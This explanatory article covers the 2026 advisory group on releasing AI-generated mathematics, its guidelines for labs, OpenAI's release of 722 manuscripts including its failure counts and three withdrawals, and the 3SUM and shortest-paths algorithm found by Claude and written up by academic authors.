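On 21 September 2026, ten days after the Fields medallists published their statement, nine mathematicians announced that they had formed a group to advise AI companies on releasing mathematical results. They already had their first case, because OpenAI said it had unpublished solutions to more than 100 open problems, all produced by an internal model. Eight days later the group issued guidelines for all AI labs.

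### How the group began

The model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had since resolved long-standing problems "across most areas of mathematics", at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI gave no details of the results.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They declined and, with OpenAI's agreement, formed an independent group and invited others to join. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the group's nine members, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to give advice that any company could use.

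The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, has these members:

- François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris)
- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study and Gran Sasso Science Institute)
- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London)
- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley and the Simons Institute)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford and the Isaac Newton Institute)
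- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

Several of them knew the earlier disputes first-hand. Gowers and Wood had reviewed the unit-distance proof, and Hairer and Srivastava had helped organise First Proof. Their starting positions differed, since Hairer had signed the medallists' statement and Gowers had refused to.

The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group and helps with computing, legal questions and communications. No company pays the members. They promised to publish their recommendations on their own website, and offered to advise any company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. They have no say in what a company decides, and they insist that the company remains responsible for its decisions.

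The group and OpenAI described the first task differently. OpenAI wrote in a one-line summary that the group would "guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". In AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the members agreed only to advise OpenAI on coordinating the release of results it reported having, and did not offer to check the proofs. Readers of OpenAI's summary alone could have thought that nine eminent mathematicians would vouch for the results.

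### What 600 replies can support

The group asked mathematicians for advice through a form on its website, which it advertised in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. It received more than 600 replies before it published the guidelines on 29 September. Anyone who came across the form could choose to answer it, so the respondents probably included a high share of people who follow the AI disputes closely. It is harder to guess how this affected the answers, because mathematicians who wanted nothing to do with OpenAI may have ignored the form or been especially keen to fill it in.

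AGMAI wrote in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that its recommendations had the support of "a clear plurality of respondents". A plurality is the largest share, which can be less than half. The group gave no percentage, and it had promised to keep individual replies private unless their writers agreed to publication.

Survey respondents were also asked about only one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details, whereas the guidelines apply to every lab and to single results as well as large batches. The group wrote its recommendations after reading the replies, so a respondent who supported the general approach did not necessarily support every provision. The survey quickly collected ideas and objections, and the replies make it unlikely that the nine members were promoting a view that only they held. However, the replies cannot show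 that most mathematicians agree with the guidelines.

### The request to stop

The mathematicians began the guidelines by asking labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. They wrote that they did not endorse this practice and were giving further advice only because some labs were already doing it.

A lab could meet the request by not working on such problems or by releasing a model before trying it on them. Under either approach, OpenAI could not have published its unit-distance proof, its ten August results and its Navier–Stokes proof as it did, because they all came from internal models. If OpenAI had released the models first, outsiders could have rerun the work, and specialists could have tried the models on their own problems before the company did.

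A lab would probably object that it needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, and that difficult mathematics is a convenient test because a computer can check a formal proof. But the lab could use solved but unpublished questions, as First Proof did, without taking an open problem away from anyone. It is unclear whether the group would accept such tests on an internal model, since it did not define "advanced" and worded the request broadly.

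The rest of the document is for labs that continue anyway. The group based it on three principles:

1. Labs that produce significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
2. Labs that release substantial work which people do not yet understand must make sure that understanding follows, and should help to pay for it.
3. Mathematicians, not the labs, should direct the work of understanding the results.

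### Papers that a mathematician understands

These principles rest on the rule that authors should understand their paper's argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group calls this rule one of the most important in mathematics. Older codes left the need to understand the argument implicit, but AI made it necessary to state it.

If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants that person to follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it. At the talks, colleagues can test that understanding by asking about any step.

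This first route does not require the mathematician to have found the proof, so it suits someone like the postdoc in the earlier hypothetical example. The group did not settle who should be listed as an author, but in practice a lab that submits to a journal needs at least one eligible human author. A lab with OpenAI's authorship policy would have to change that policy or find a journal that lets the responsible person be listed as something other than an author.

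The guidelines also leave a gap between the two routes, because the detailed requirements on prompts, costs and failed attempts fall under the second route, for papers nobody yet understands. If an employee understands a proof, the lab can follow the first route, where the traditional customs never required authors to count the other problems they had failed to solve. The unit-distance proof could have taken the first route, since several mathematicians understood it before publication. Wood's complaint that OpenAI had not shown how often its models failed would then have remained unanswered.

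The boundary is not entirely clear either. The heading of the second route refers to papers "not yet understood by anybody", but the text below it covers output that the people who prompted the model do not understand, which someone else might. For example, the employees who ran the Navier–Stokes agents had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, but a specialist elsewhere could have learned the proof and taken responsibility for it.

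### Literature searches and readable proofs

For the second route, the group first asks labs to improve the papers themselves. They should search the literature thoroughly for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers where those ideas first appeared, even if the lab's model discovered them independently.

This provision would have settled the August argument over sphere packing. OpenAI would have had to cite Stephen Miller and Henry Cohn's paper whether or not it was in the training data.

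The lab should also prompt its model, or another, to rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. The group objected to long-winded reasoning and invented terminology that make a paper almost impossible to follow. Henry Yuen had made a similar complaint about the write-up of the quantum proof.

The group gave these jobs to the labs because language models make them easy. If a lab skips them, every reader has to do the same work separately. But the group conceded that models may not yet cite or explain as well as mathematicians expect. In that case, a lab must do the best it can with its models and support the people who finish the work.

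Using a model to search the literature has a weakness, because a model that missed a source while writing a proof may miss it again when someone asks it for references. GPT-5 was good at finding forgotten solutions to Erdős problems, but other systems left out important sources in First Proof. A specialist who knows the relevant papers could often spot such an omission quickly, but the guidelines do not ask labs to show a specialist the draft.

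### Repositories and marketing

Labs should deposit results promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. The repository should give each paper a permanent, citable identifier and record every later change. The group thought allowing readers to comment on papers would be particularly useful.

OpenAI had published its August results on its own website and corrected them there. The corrections were welcome, but a reader following an old citation needs to know which version it refers to. An independent repository would preserve both versions even if OpenAI later changed or removed the pages.

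arXiv meets most of these conditions, but because of its rules on authorship, a lab with a proof that nobody understands may have no one who can properly submit it there. Mathematicians had already begun to build alternatives. In Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples presented a site where mathematicians can discuss AI-generated results, correct them and trace where the ideas came from. Trombetti argued that the existing publication system was not designed for such papers, in which one person may have chosen the problem, guided the search and selected the final argument while a model wrote the mathematics.

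Under the same provision, labs should not use mathematical results as marketing for their models. The group said this practice places a large burden on mathematicians, who have to deal with the consequences without sharing in the benefits. It did not explain how to tell marketing from an ordinary announcement. Moving a paper to an independent repository would not stop a company from publishing an exaggerated blog post on the same day, as the earlier disputes over wording show.

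### Prompts, cost and formal proof

For each result, the lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation. The group also strongly encouraged labs to release further material, such as the model's unedited first draft.

The prompts can show how much a person contributed, such as whether they suggested a method or only stated the problem. OpenAI's missing First Proof transcripts had made this hard to judge. The early drafts could also show whether a missing reference was absent from the start or disappeared during editing.

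A summary of the reasoning is less useful because the lab decides what to leave out. The list also leaves out the training data, so a company could publish everything on it and still not answer the question Andreas Thom and Tristan Buckmaster had asked about their private chats.

The group wants labs to supply a formal proof wherever possible. It asks for a "challenge file" for Comparator, a program that checks whether a Lean proof proves the theorem stated in that file. Mathematicians can then compare this short file with the theorem in the paper, without reading thousands of lines of code. The group says labs should also include copyright notices and a standard file describing the formalization. It suggests adding data that link each part of the paper to the corresponding Lean code.

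If a formal proof would delay publication too long, the lab can release the paper without one. But it should say how far the formalization has got, for example that the Lean code assumes certain accepted theorems. Both Lean versions of the unit-distance proof assumed such theorems.

### Counting the failures

Each release should explain how the lab came to use AI on that problem. For Navier–Stokes, that would include the rumour about Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI mentioned in its announcement. The explanation lets readers see whether the lab chose the problem from a general list or because someone else seemed close to solving it.

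If a lab releases many results together, it should publish a separate document that lists them all. The document should also explain how the lab chose the problems and state how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve. Without the number of failures, readers can't estimate the models' success rate. If a model solves 100 problems out of 200, a researcher might reasonably expect it to solve the next similar one about half the time, compared with about 1% of the time if it solves 100 out of 10,000.

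These guidelines were the first to ask labs for an attempt count, which the Leiden Declaration had left out. But the count covers only problems of "comparable difficulty", and nobody knows exactly how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. A lab could therefore omit a failure by deciding that the problem was harder than the rest. A complete list of the problems tried, with the time spent on each, would let readers make their own comparison. The guidelines also ask for the failure count only when a lab releases many results, so a lab could avoid giving it by announcing one theorem at a time.

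### Paying people to understand the results

Mathematicians still have much work to do after a model produces a correct proof, as the medallists had also argued. The group wants the labs to support this work, including the search for applications, with money and other help in proportion to the importance and complexity of what they release.

Two weeks earlier, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) had explained why even people who only want answers should care about this work. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Cohn argued that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so mathematicians cannot usefully give them answers without the reasons. On this view, a lab that releases a proof nobody understands leaves part of the job to others.

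Nonprofit institutions that already have procedures for distributing funds would choose which projects receive the money, rather than the lab or the advisory group. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), a Spanish summary of the guidelines, gives grants and conferences as examples of what the money could support.

This arrangement addresses two conflicts of interest. A lab that chose the projects could favour friendly researchers or the results that made its model look best. The advisory group could have seemed to be asking for money for its own members, several of whom work at research institutes. Mathematicians who depend on the fund may still hesitate to criticise the companies paying into it, even if those companies never see an application. That risk would be smaller if several labs contributed and none could withdraw its money in response to criticism.

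### Access to the models

The document ends by discussing access to powerful models. According to Alonso, the group calls for equitable access to avoid dividing the world's researchers into a hierarchy. Capucci (2026) agreed on Mastodon with the guidelines' point that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access than by solving the problems themselves.

Access to AI models was already unequal. Gowers had received free early access to OpenAI's models, while most mathematicians had to wait for a public release and pay for the larger subscriptions. During the wait, a well-connected researcher can solve a problem that an equally good researcher without early access cannot. A lab's own staff have an even bigger advantage, since they can use the newest model with far more computing power than any customer could afford.

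Wider access would also help with the guidelines' other aims. A specialist who uses a model on a familiar problem is more likely to recognise an old idea in the answer, and can work out the argument as it develops. Wider access would not make everyone equal, because a mathematician with the same model but an ordinary budget could not have repeated OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Release as soon as possible, with no notice

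The group asks labs to stop this kind of testing, but it wants them to publish any significant results they already have as soon as they responsibly can. Keeping results secret can waste other researchers' time. After OpenAI announced more than 100 solutions without details, a doctoral student could not tell whether a thesis problem was among them, and might have spent months on a question the company had already answered.

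The steps for releasing a result don't require a lab to notify the people the result affects. A lab must cite the mathematicians whose theorems a proof uses, but it need not contact them. It also need not contact anyone known to be working on the same problem, and it has no duties to them beyond those it has to all mathematicians. The steps don't require independent review before publication either. Papers on the first route go to a journal after they appear as preprints, while those on the second route rely on formal proof and readers' comments.

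In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI could therefore have complied without speaking to Buckmaster and Alpöge. "As soon as possible" could even have been a reason not to wait for them. The principle is better suited to the situation in the survey, where a company already held a large collection of finished results. When there is one result and a known competitor, a week's delay does little harm to other researchers and may let the competitor finish writing.

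### Criticism of the group and Hairer's reply

People questioned the group as soon as it appeared. Hairer (2026) answered them in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* on 22 September, a week before the guidelines came out. Hairer accepted that OpenAI had first prompted the group's formation, in response to the medallists' statement, but maintained that the group was "genuinely independent". Hairer wrote that OpenAI had not contacted all nine members beforehand and that nobody else took part in their discussions. The members had signed nothing limiting what they could say publicly or whom they could consult, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

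Hairer did not explain what those requirements covered, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members knew about the unpublished results. The best evidence of the group's independence came a week later, when it opened its guidelines by asking OpenAI to stop the testing that had produced those results, which a board set up to please the company would be unlikely to do.

The group's claim to represent mathematicians is weaker. No one elected the nine members, and Hairer admitted that they "clearly don't form a representative sample". All their listed affiliations are in Europe or the United States, mostly at famous institutions. Researchers at poorer universities may have different priorities, such as getting access to a model at all. They could comment through the public form, but the nine members decided what to do with the replies. Hairer answered that the group aimed to represent the whole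 community as well as it could, and might fail.

Another worry was that OpenAI would use the group for publicity. The blogger Manton Reece thought the company had rushed out the Navier–Stokes proof and called its announcement of the group "a good reset" (Reece 2026). Hairer expected the labs to spin whatever the group said, but thought a refusal would have been even better publicity for OpenAI, which could have portrayed mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".

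Events soon gave the critics some support. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with its large release on 6 October, that it had consulted the group and drawn on its advice. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes this way of publishing, accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the group while ignoring its opening request. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026). OpenAI had claimed only to have used the group's advice, not to have its approval, but a casual reader could easily miss the difference. The association could point to the contradiction because the group had published its request.

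Hairer also gave reasons for talking to the labs. He called their recent standards of scholarship "abject" and asked how mathematicians could complain if they refused to explain how to do better. He had signed a statement calling on the companies to help address these problems, and thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to speak to one of them. These are good reasons for somebody to give advice, but they don't explain why it should be these nine people.

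Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, doubted that advice would help. He said the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to teach them the standards if they had been interested, and suggested that mathematicians organise themselves and study the new tools instead. OpenAI had in fact hired some, including Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, so ignorance of the standards cannot explain its mistakes. The group cannot force a lab to follow its recommendations, but an employee who wants another week to check the references can now show a manager a published list of what mathematicians expect.

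## The release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, a week after the advisory group issued its guidelines, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. They came from the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The release allowed mathematicians to compare the guidelines with what a lab did in practice. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours.

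### What OpenAI released

OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts in a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing files and tracking changes to them. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, each covering one result or a few related ones.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. The most famous result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson's readers that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

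OpenAI titled one group of results "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors". The title means that you need at least six colours to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The company also reported advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems that were still open, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which is a weaker claim than having solved them.

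*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results in this release came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that spends longer on hard questions.

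That average covers only the results OpenAI published. If the model spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. The real total could be higher or lower, depending on how long the model spent on the problems it didn't solve.

Published figures for the share of the release with Lean code range from about 42% to about 45%. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) gives the higher figure, which counts papers and comes to roughly 325 of the 722. The figures depend on the date, because OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. They also depend on whether papers or groups of papers are counted. Fortnow's guide marks a group, which may include several papers, as formalized if the repository contains Lean code for it.

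### Roughly one success in eleven

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18% but would count some problems twice.

Even 9.3% is approximate. A group may report progress on a problem without solving it, so the rate for complete solutions is probably lower. But a group that settles several of the 4,000 problems counts only once.

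To judge whether the model could solve a particular problem, a mathematician needs its success rate on problems of similar difficulty, not just its overall rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model solved 312 of 1,000 fairly easy problems and 60 of the 3,000 harder ones. Its overall rate would still be 9.3%, but it would have solved 31% of the easier problems and 2% of the harder ones. The advisory group had asked labs to count failures "of comparable difficulty" because an overall rate can hide such differences.

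The success rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. If its mathematicians favoured questions that looked suitable for a model, the model would do worse on open problems picked at random. The selection also makes it hard to measure progress since January, when AI attempts on Erdős problems had succeeded only one or two percent of the time. Many different people made those attempts, and they worked on different problems.

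The count was still an improvement on August, when OpenAI published ten successes and said only that the model had failed on some other major problems. Readers of the October release could see that the model failed about ten times for every success, so the 372 results are less likely to give the impression that it can answer any question.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October concerned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The conjecture is about shapes, possibly with many dimensions, that polynomial equations define. Mathematicians study such a shape by sorting the surfaces inside it into classes, as they might sort loops on a doughnut by how often each goes round the hole. They call a class algebraic if it comes from a smaller shape that polynomial equations also define. The conjecture is that every class that passes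 a certain test from calculus is a combination of algebraic ones.

One of the withdrawn manuscripts is titled "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds". An abelian eightfold is a higher-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut. Some of these shapes have extra symmetries that give rise to Weil classes. These classes pass the test, but it is hard to find smaller shapes that would account for them, so André Weil suggested looking among them for a counterexample to the conjecture. The manuscript was supposed to show that the Weil classes on one family of eightfolds are algebraic.

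OpenAI attributed the withdrawals to a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. This can break a proof that needs two quantities to cancel, since 5 − 5 is zero but 5 + 5 is not. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

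The theorems may still be true despite the withdrawals. An error in a proof removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but somebody may later repair the proof or find another, as Wiles did after the gap in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Refuting the statement about eightfolds would require finding a Weil class that is not algebraic. Such a class would also disprove the Hodge conjecture, so its discovery would have been widely reported.

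OpenAI also made 14 revisions and 13 citation updates in the first days. Mathematicians often correct or withdraw preprints, and a company that does so within a day and gives the reason is acting as a careful author should. But the errors show that OpenAI was still checking manuscripts after publishing them. The repository's introduction, as Fortnow's guide quotes it, warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

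### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, were withdrawn on the first day. An error rate of 0.4% would be impressively low for work that nobody had refereed, but the model's error rate may be higher because this figure includes only errors that led to a withdrawal that day.

Nobody can read 722 research papers in a day. If one specialist spent two weeks on each of the 372 groups, the work would take about 14 years in total. Readers will probably find errors in manuscripts on famous problems sooner than errors in those on obscure ones, because more people will look.

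The three manuscripts failed because of the same mistake, so the first day produced only one independent error. A mistake in a widely used construction could invalidate many papers at once, while hundreds of others that did not rely on it would be unaffected.

A complete Lean proof would have exposed the wrong sign, so errors of this kind should occur only in the roughly 400 manuscripts that don't have one. To estimate their error rate, mathematicians would have to choose some at random and referee them fully. Even if they checked 40 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. They would also have to decide what counts as an error, since a gap that an expert can fill in an afternoon is much less serious than one that invalidates the theorem.

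### What the Lean proofs leave unchecked

Even when a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a person must still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the paper claims.

In the colouring problem, for example, the claim that five colours are not enough should cover every colouring. If the person or model that wrote the code allowed only colourings in which each colour covers a region with a well-defined area, the theorem would be weaker, but the kernel would still accept its proof. A reader who saw the words "colouring of the plane with five colours" might not notice the problem without checking how the code defined a colouring.

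Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. Its main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because every expression in Lean must have a value. A formula that makes no sense in ordinary mathematics may therefore be acceptable in Lean, and a theorem may be true there for a case that its author meant to exclude. Lean proofs can also take earlier theorems as assumptions, as both versions of the unit-distance proof did. If someone copies one of those theorems incorrectly, everything that depends on it becomes doubtful.

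The short challenge file that the advisory group recommended makes this comparison much easier, but somebody who knows the subject still has to read the file. For the Unique Games Conjecture, that person would need to check the final statement and the definitions of a game, the best score players can get, and NP-hardness.

Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new. The solutions that GPT-5 found in old papers in 2025 were correct, so Lean would have accepted formal versions of them.

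Judging whether a result matters requires an understanding of the field. After the release, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had produced the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", TechSpot reported. Moshkovitz valued the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for its new construction. Both judgements depend on knowing what others had tried, and a proof passing the kernel's check would not establish either.

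At a Harvard summit on 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry agreed that formal proof should supplement existing practice. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that authors should understand their paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, unless they clearly divide the roles among themselves. It adds that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility." OpenAI's manuscripts have no named human author to take that responsibility.

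### Citations and readability

The manuscripts had more extensive references than critics of the August release might have expected. Will DePue's website *Cited by AGI* counts 16,576 references to the work of 9,399 people, or about 23 per manuscript. The most cited mathematician was Osamu Fujino, with 120 citations in 37 manuscripts. Terence Tao had 103, in 36 of the 372 groups.

These totals show that OpenAI cited earlier work, but not whether it cited the closest sources, the subject of Melanie Matchett Wood's complaint in May. The ranking is also a poor measure of whose ideas the model used, because related manuscripts in one group may cite the same paper several times, and a reference may support either a routine definition or the central idea of a proof.

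On 24 October four mathematicians wrote on Tao's blog that OpenAI's write-ups could be hard to understand and could have incomplete citations. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve the write-ups in a separate repository, and asked for volunteers to review the changes in each subject. A mathematician who noticed a missing reference could add it there without waiting for the company. This also meant that volunteers were doing work the advisory group had assigned to the labs.

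### How the release compares with the guidelines

The table covers the advisory group's main requests for results that nobody yet fully understands.

| What the group asked for | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Not met | OpenAI defended the practice and said it would continue |
| Release significant results as soon as responsibly possible | Met | OpenAI said on 21 September that it had more than 100 solutions, and published 15 days later |
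| Search the literature and cite the sources of ideas | Partly met | The manuscripts have many references, but Nellore and colleagues warned that citations can be incomplete |
| Write readable papers | Partly met | The same four mathematicians found that the papers can be difficult to understand; OpenAI promised to improve future ones |
| Use a repository that no lab controls and that records changes | Partly met | GitHub records the changes, but OpenAI controls the repository |
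| Avoid using results as marketing | Partly met | OpenAI described the results soberly, but also told readers that it was preparing to release the model |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Partly met | OpenAI gave no public name for the model, summarized its reasoning for 10 results, and stated computation in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalize proofs where possible and state how far this has got | Partly met | About 45% of papers have Lean code, and OpenAI warned that others may have problems |
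| Explain how the lab chose the problems, and count failures of comparable difficulty | Partly met | OpenAI published statistics on its attempts, but the total of about 4,000 does not separate easy problems from hard ones |
| Fund the work of understanding, with independent institutions choosing the projects | Partly met | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, but did not say who would choose them |
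| Give researchers equitable access to powerful models | Not met | The model was still internal on the day of the release |

Several of these verdicts depend on judgement, especially the one on marketing. The one on the repository is clearer, because OpenAI said it was still looking at community-hosted alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines, in effect admitting that GitHub did not. OpenAI's ten reasoning summaries cover fewer than 3% of the groups, so readers of nearly all the papers can't see which approaches the model tried first or where an idea entered the proof.

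OpenAI refused the first request because, it said, it must keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for researchers faster. That reason justifies some testing, but not testing on 4,000 open problems. A random sample of 400 would have given the success rate to within about three percentage points and left the other 3,600 problems for people to work on with the model after its release. The more likely explanation for the scale is that OpenAI wanted the theorems as well as the measurement.

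### The reactions

The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In the same statement, it called the publication of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It also rejected the company's claim that the release advanced mathematics, and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

The association was right that nobody could give so many papers proper attention. But holding most of them back, the alternative it implies, would have left researchers working on questions that OpenAI had already answered. The company could have avoided both problems by publishing a list of every statement it believed it had proved, then releasing the papers in batches as people finished checking them, which would also have given it time to find the sign error.

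The association's claim that the release did not advance mathematics is harder to defend. Computer scientists can use a correct proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to identify which approximation methods they can stop trying to improve, even before anyone understands the argument well enough to teach it. Kontorovich's reaction also shows that not all mathematicians shared the association's view. TechSpot reported that others worried less about the value of the results than about whether they could build on them without access to the model.

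Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". People still have to do the rest of the work. Harvard CMSA recommends that departments credit people for turning a significant AI proof into readable mathematics, and give less weight to being first when an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort.

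The summit participants also wanted departments to value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI-generated work. A doctoral student who found half of a proof before October, and then saw the full proof in OpenAI's repository, would still have the expertise gained by working on it. The older custom gave credit mainly to whoever proved a theorem first, so the student might have received none.

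## Results released with academic authors, October to December 2026

On 5 October 2026, the day before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, computer scientists Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT posted a paper about an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. They were the paper's only authors. Anthropic had shown them the algorithm in September, so they had time to understand and improve it before it became public. AI labs tried other ways of involving academics that autumn, but they also published some of the year's biggest proofs without an academic author.

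### The 3SUM and shortest-paths paper

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, respectively. Nobody had lowered either exponent in decades of trying, so many researchers assumed it was impossible and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

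*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the assumptions that 3SUM takes essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The new algorithm has no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2% of the steps, and the authors warn that the fixed overhead is enormous. But researchers can no longer cite the old assumptions as evidence that other problems are hard.

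Earlier work had reduced both problems to one about multiplying matrices. One matrix has *N* rows and *D* columns, and the other has *D* rows and *N* columns, with *D* much smaller than *N*. Their product has *N*² entries, but the problem requires only about *N*²/√*D* of them. Calculating those one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and calculating the whole product takes at least *N*² steps.

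Claude's algorithm modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces. Claude's version skips every piece that would contribute only to unwanted entries. When *D* is small enough, it takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, fewer than are needed to write down the whole product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar shortcuts with other matrix multiplication formulas, without success.

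### What Anthropic offered and what the authors added

An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve constructions that are secure only if a problem called Zero-*k*-Clique is hard. The model instead found an algorithm that solves that problem faster than researchers had thought possible. The session used 16 million output tokens and involved no human input.

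Anthropic then approached Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had each co-written earlier work on the cryptography involved. It shared the algorithm under a confidentiality agreement, offered compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. They disclose all of this in their paper, but do not say whether they accepted the money, what the agreement covered or who the Anthropic employee was.

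The two authors simplified the algorithm's presentation. Anthropic had also supplied a step linking the algorithm to the older problems, but the authors replaced it with published results that made the connection stronger. They then worked out a version that calculates single entries on request, and used it to refute parts of three further conjectures. They had generated slightly faster algorithms with Claude's help, but left them out because those algorithms were much more complicated.

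The abstract credits Claude with discovering the main algorithm, and the two human authors take full responsibility for the paper. They also contributed substantial ideas, so they could do this without reopening the dispute over whether Claude can be an author.

After the authors finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to produce a Lean proof of the main results. The proof covers 3SUM and shortest paths for whole numbers. Readers still depend on the authors' checking for some of the other results, including the versions for real numbers and the three conjectures.

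### What the specialists could explain

Henry Yuen had complained in August that OpenAI's quantum proof did not help him understand why its approach worked. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote their main argument so that non-specialists could follow it, and explained the older methods it uses before the new idea. They also credited Arnold Schönhage's 1981 formula, on which Coppersmith's method relies. Specialists who know the literature are less likely to leave out a source like this than a company checking its own model's work.

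They also explained what the result leaves open. For example, nobody knows whether you can find three points on a line among *n* points in the plane in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. Researchers had thought this unlikely because it would also have given a faster algorithm for 3SUM. That reason no longer holds, because a faster algorithm for 3SUM now exists, but the algorithm does not solve the problem about points. Someone who knew only that the new proof was correct could easily have missed this.

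*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) also appeared the same month. The clear presentation may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, since Francesco Fournier-Facio had posted his variation on OpenAI's non-sofic group within a day.

Readers can ask Alman or Vassilevska Williams to add a missing reference, but only Anthropic can say what was in the model's training data or how many other problems the employee gave the model.

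### Confidentiality and the choice of partners

Under this arrangement, a company decides which academics learn of a result first. Alman and Vassilevska Williams were sensible choices because they were experts on both the cryptography and fast matrix multiplication. But other specialists could also have written a good paper, and they had no chance to apply. The two received an important result to develop, while other researchers may have spent September working from assumptions that Anthropic knew were false.

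If companies regularly share unpublished results with academics, academics will have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose these authors for being friendly to it, but a researcher hoping for the next unpublished theorem might hesitate to criticise the company. The offer of money adds to the concern. Readers would need to know whether the authors accepted it, and on what conditions, to judge whether it could have influenced the paper.

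Confidentiality lets authors write without a competitor rushing them, but it can also prevent them from asking a colleague about a doubtful step or a possible source, and it makes overlapping work harder to notice. In the unclonable encryption case earlier in the year, the two groups got in touch because a student knew people in both. If two companies had bound different academics to secrecy, such a student might have been unable to say anything.

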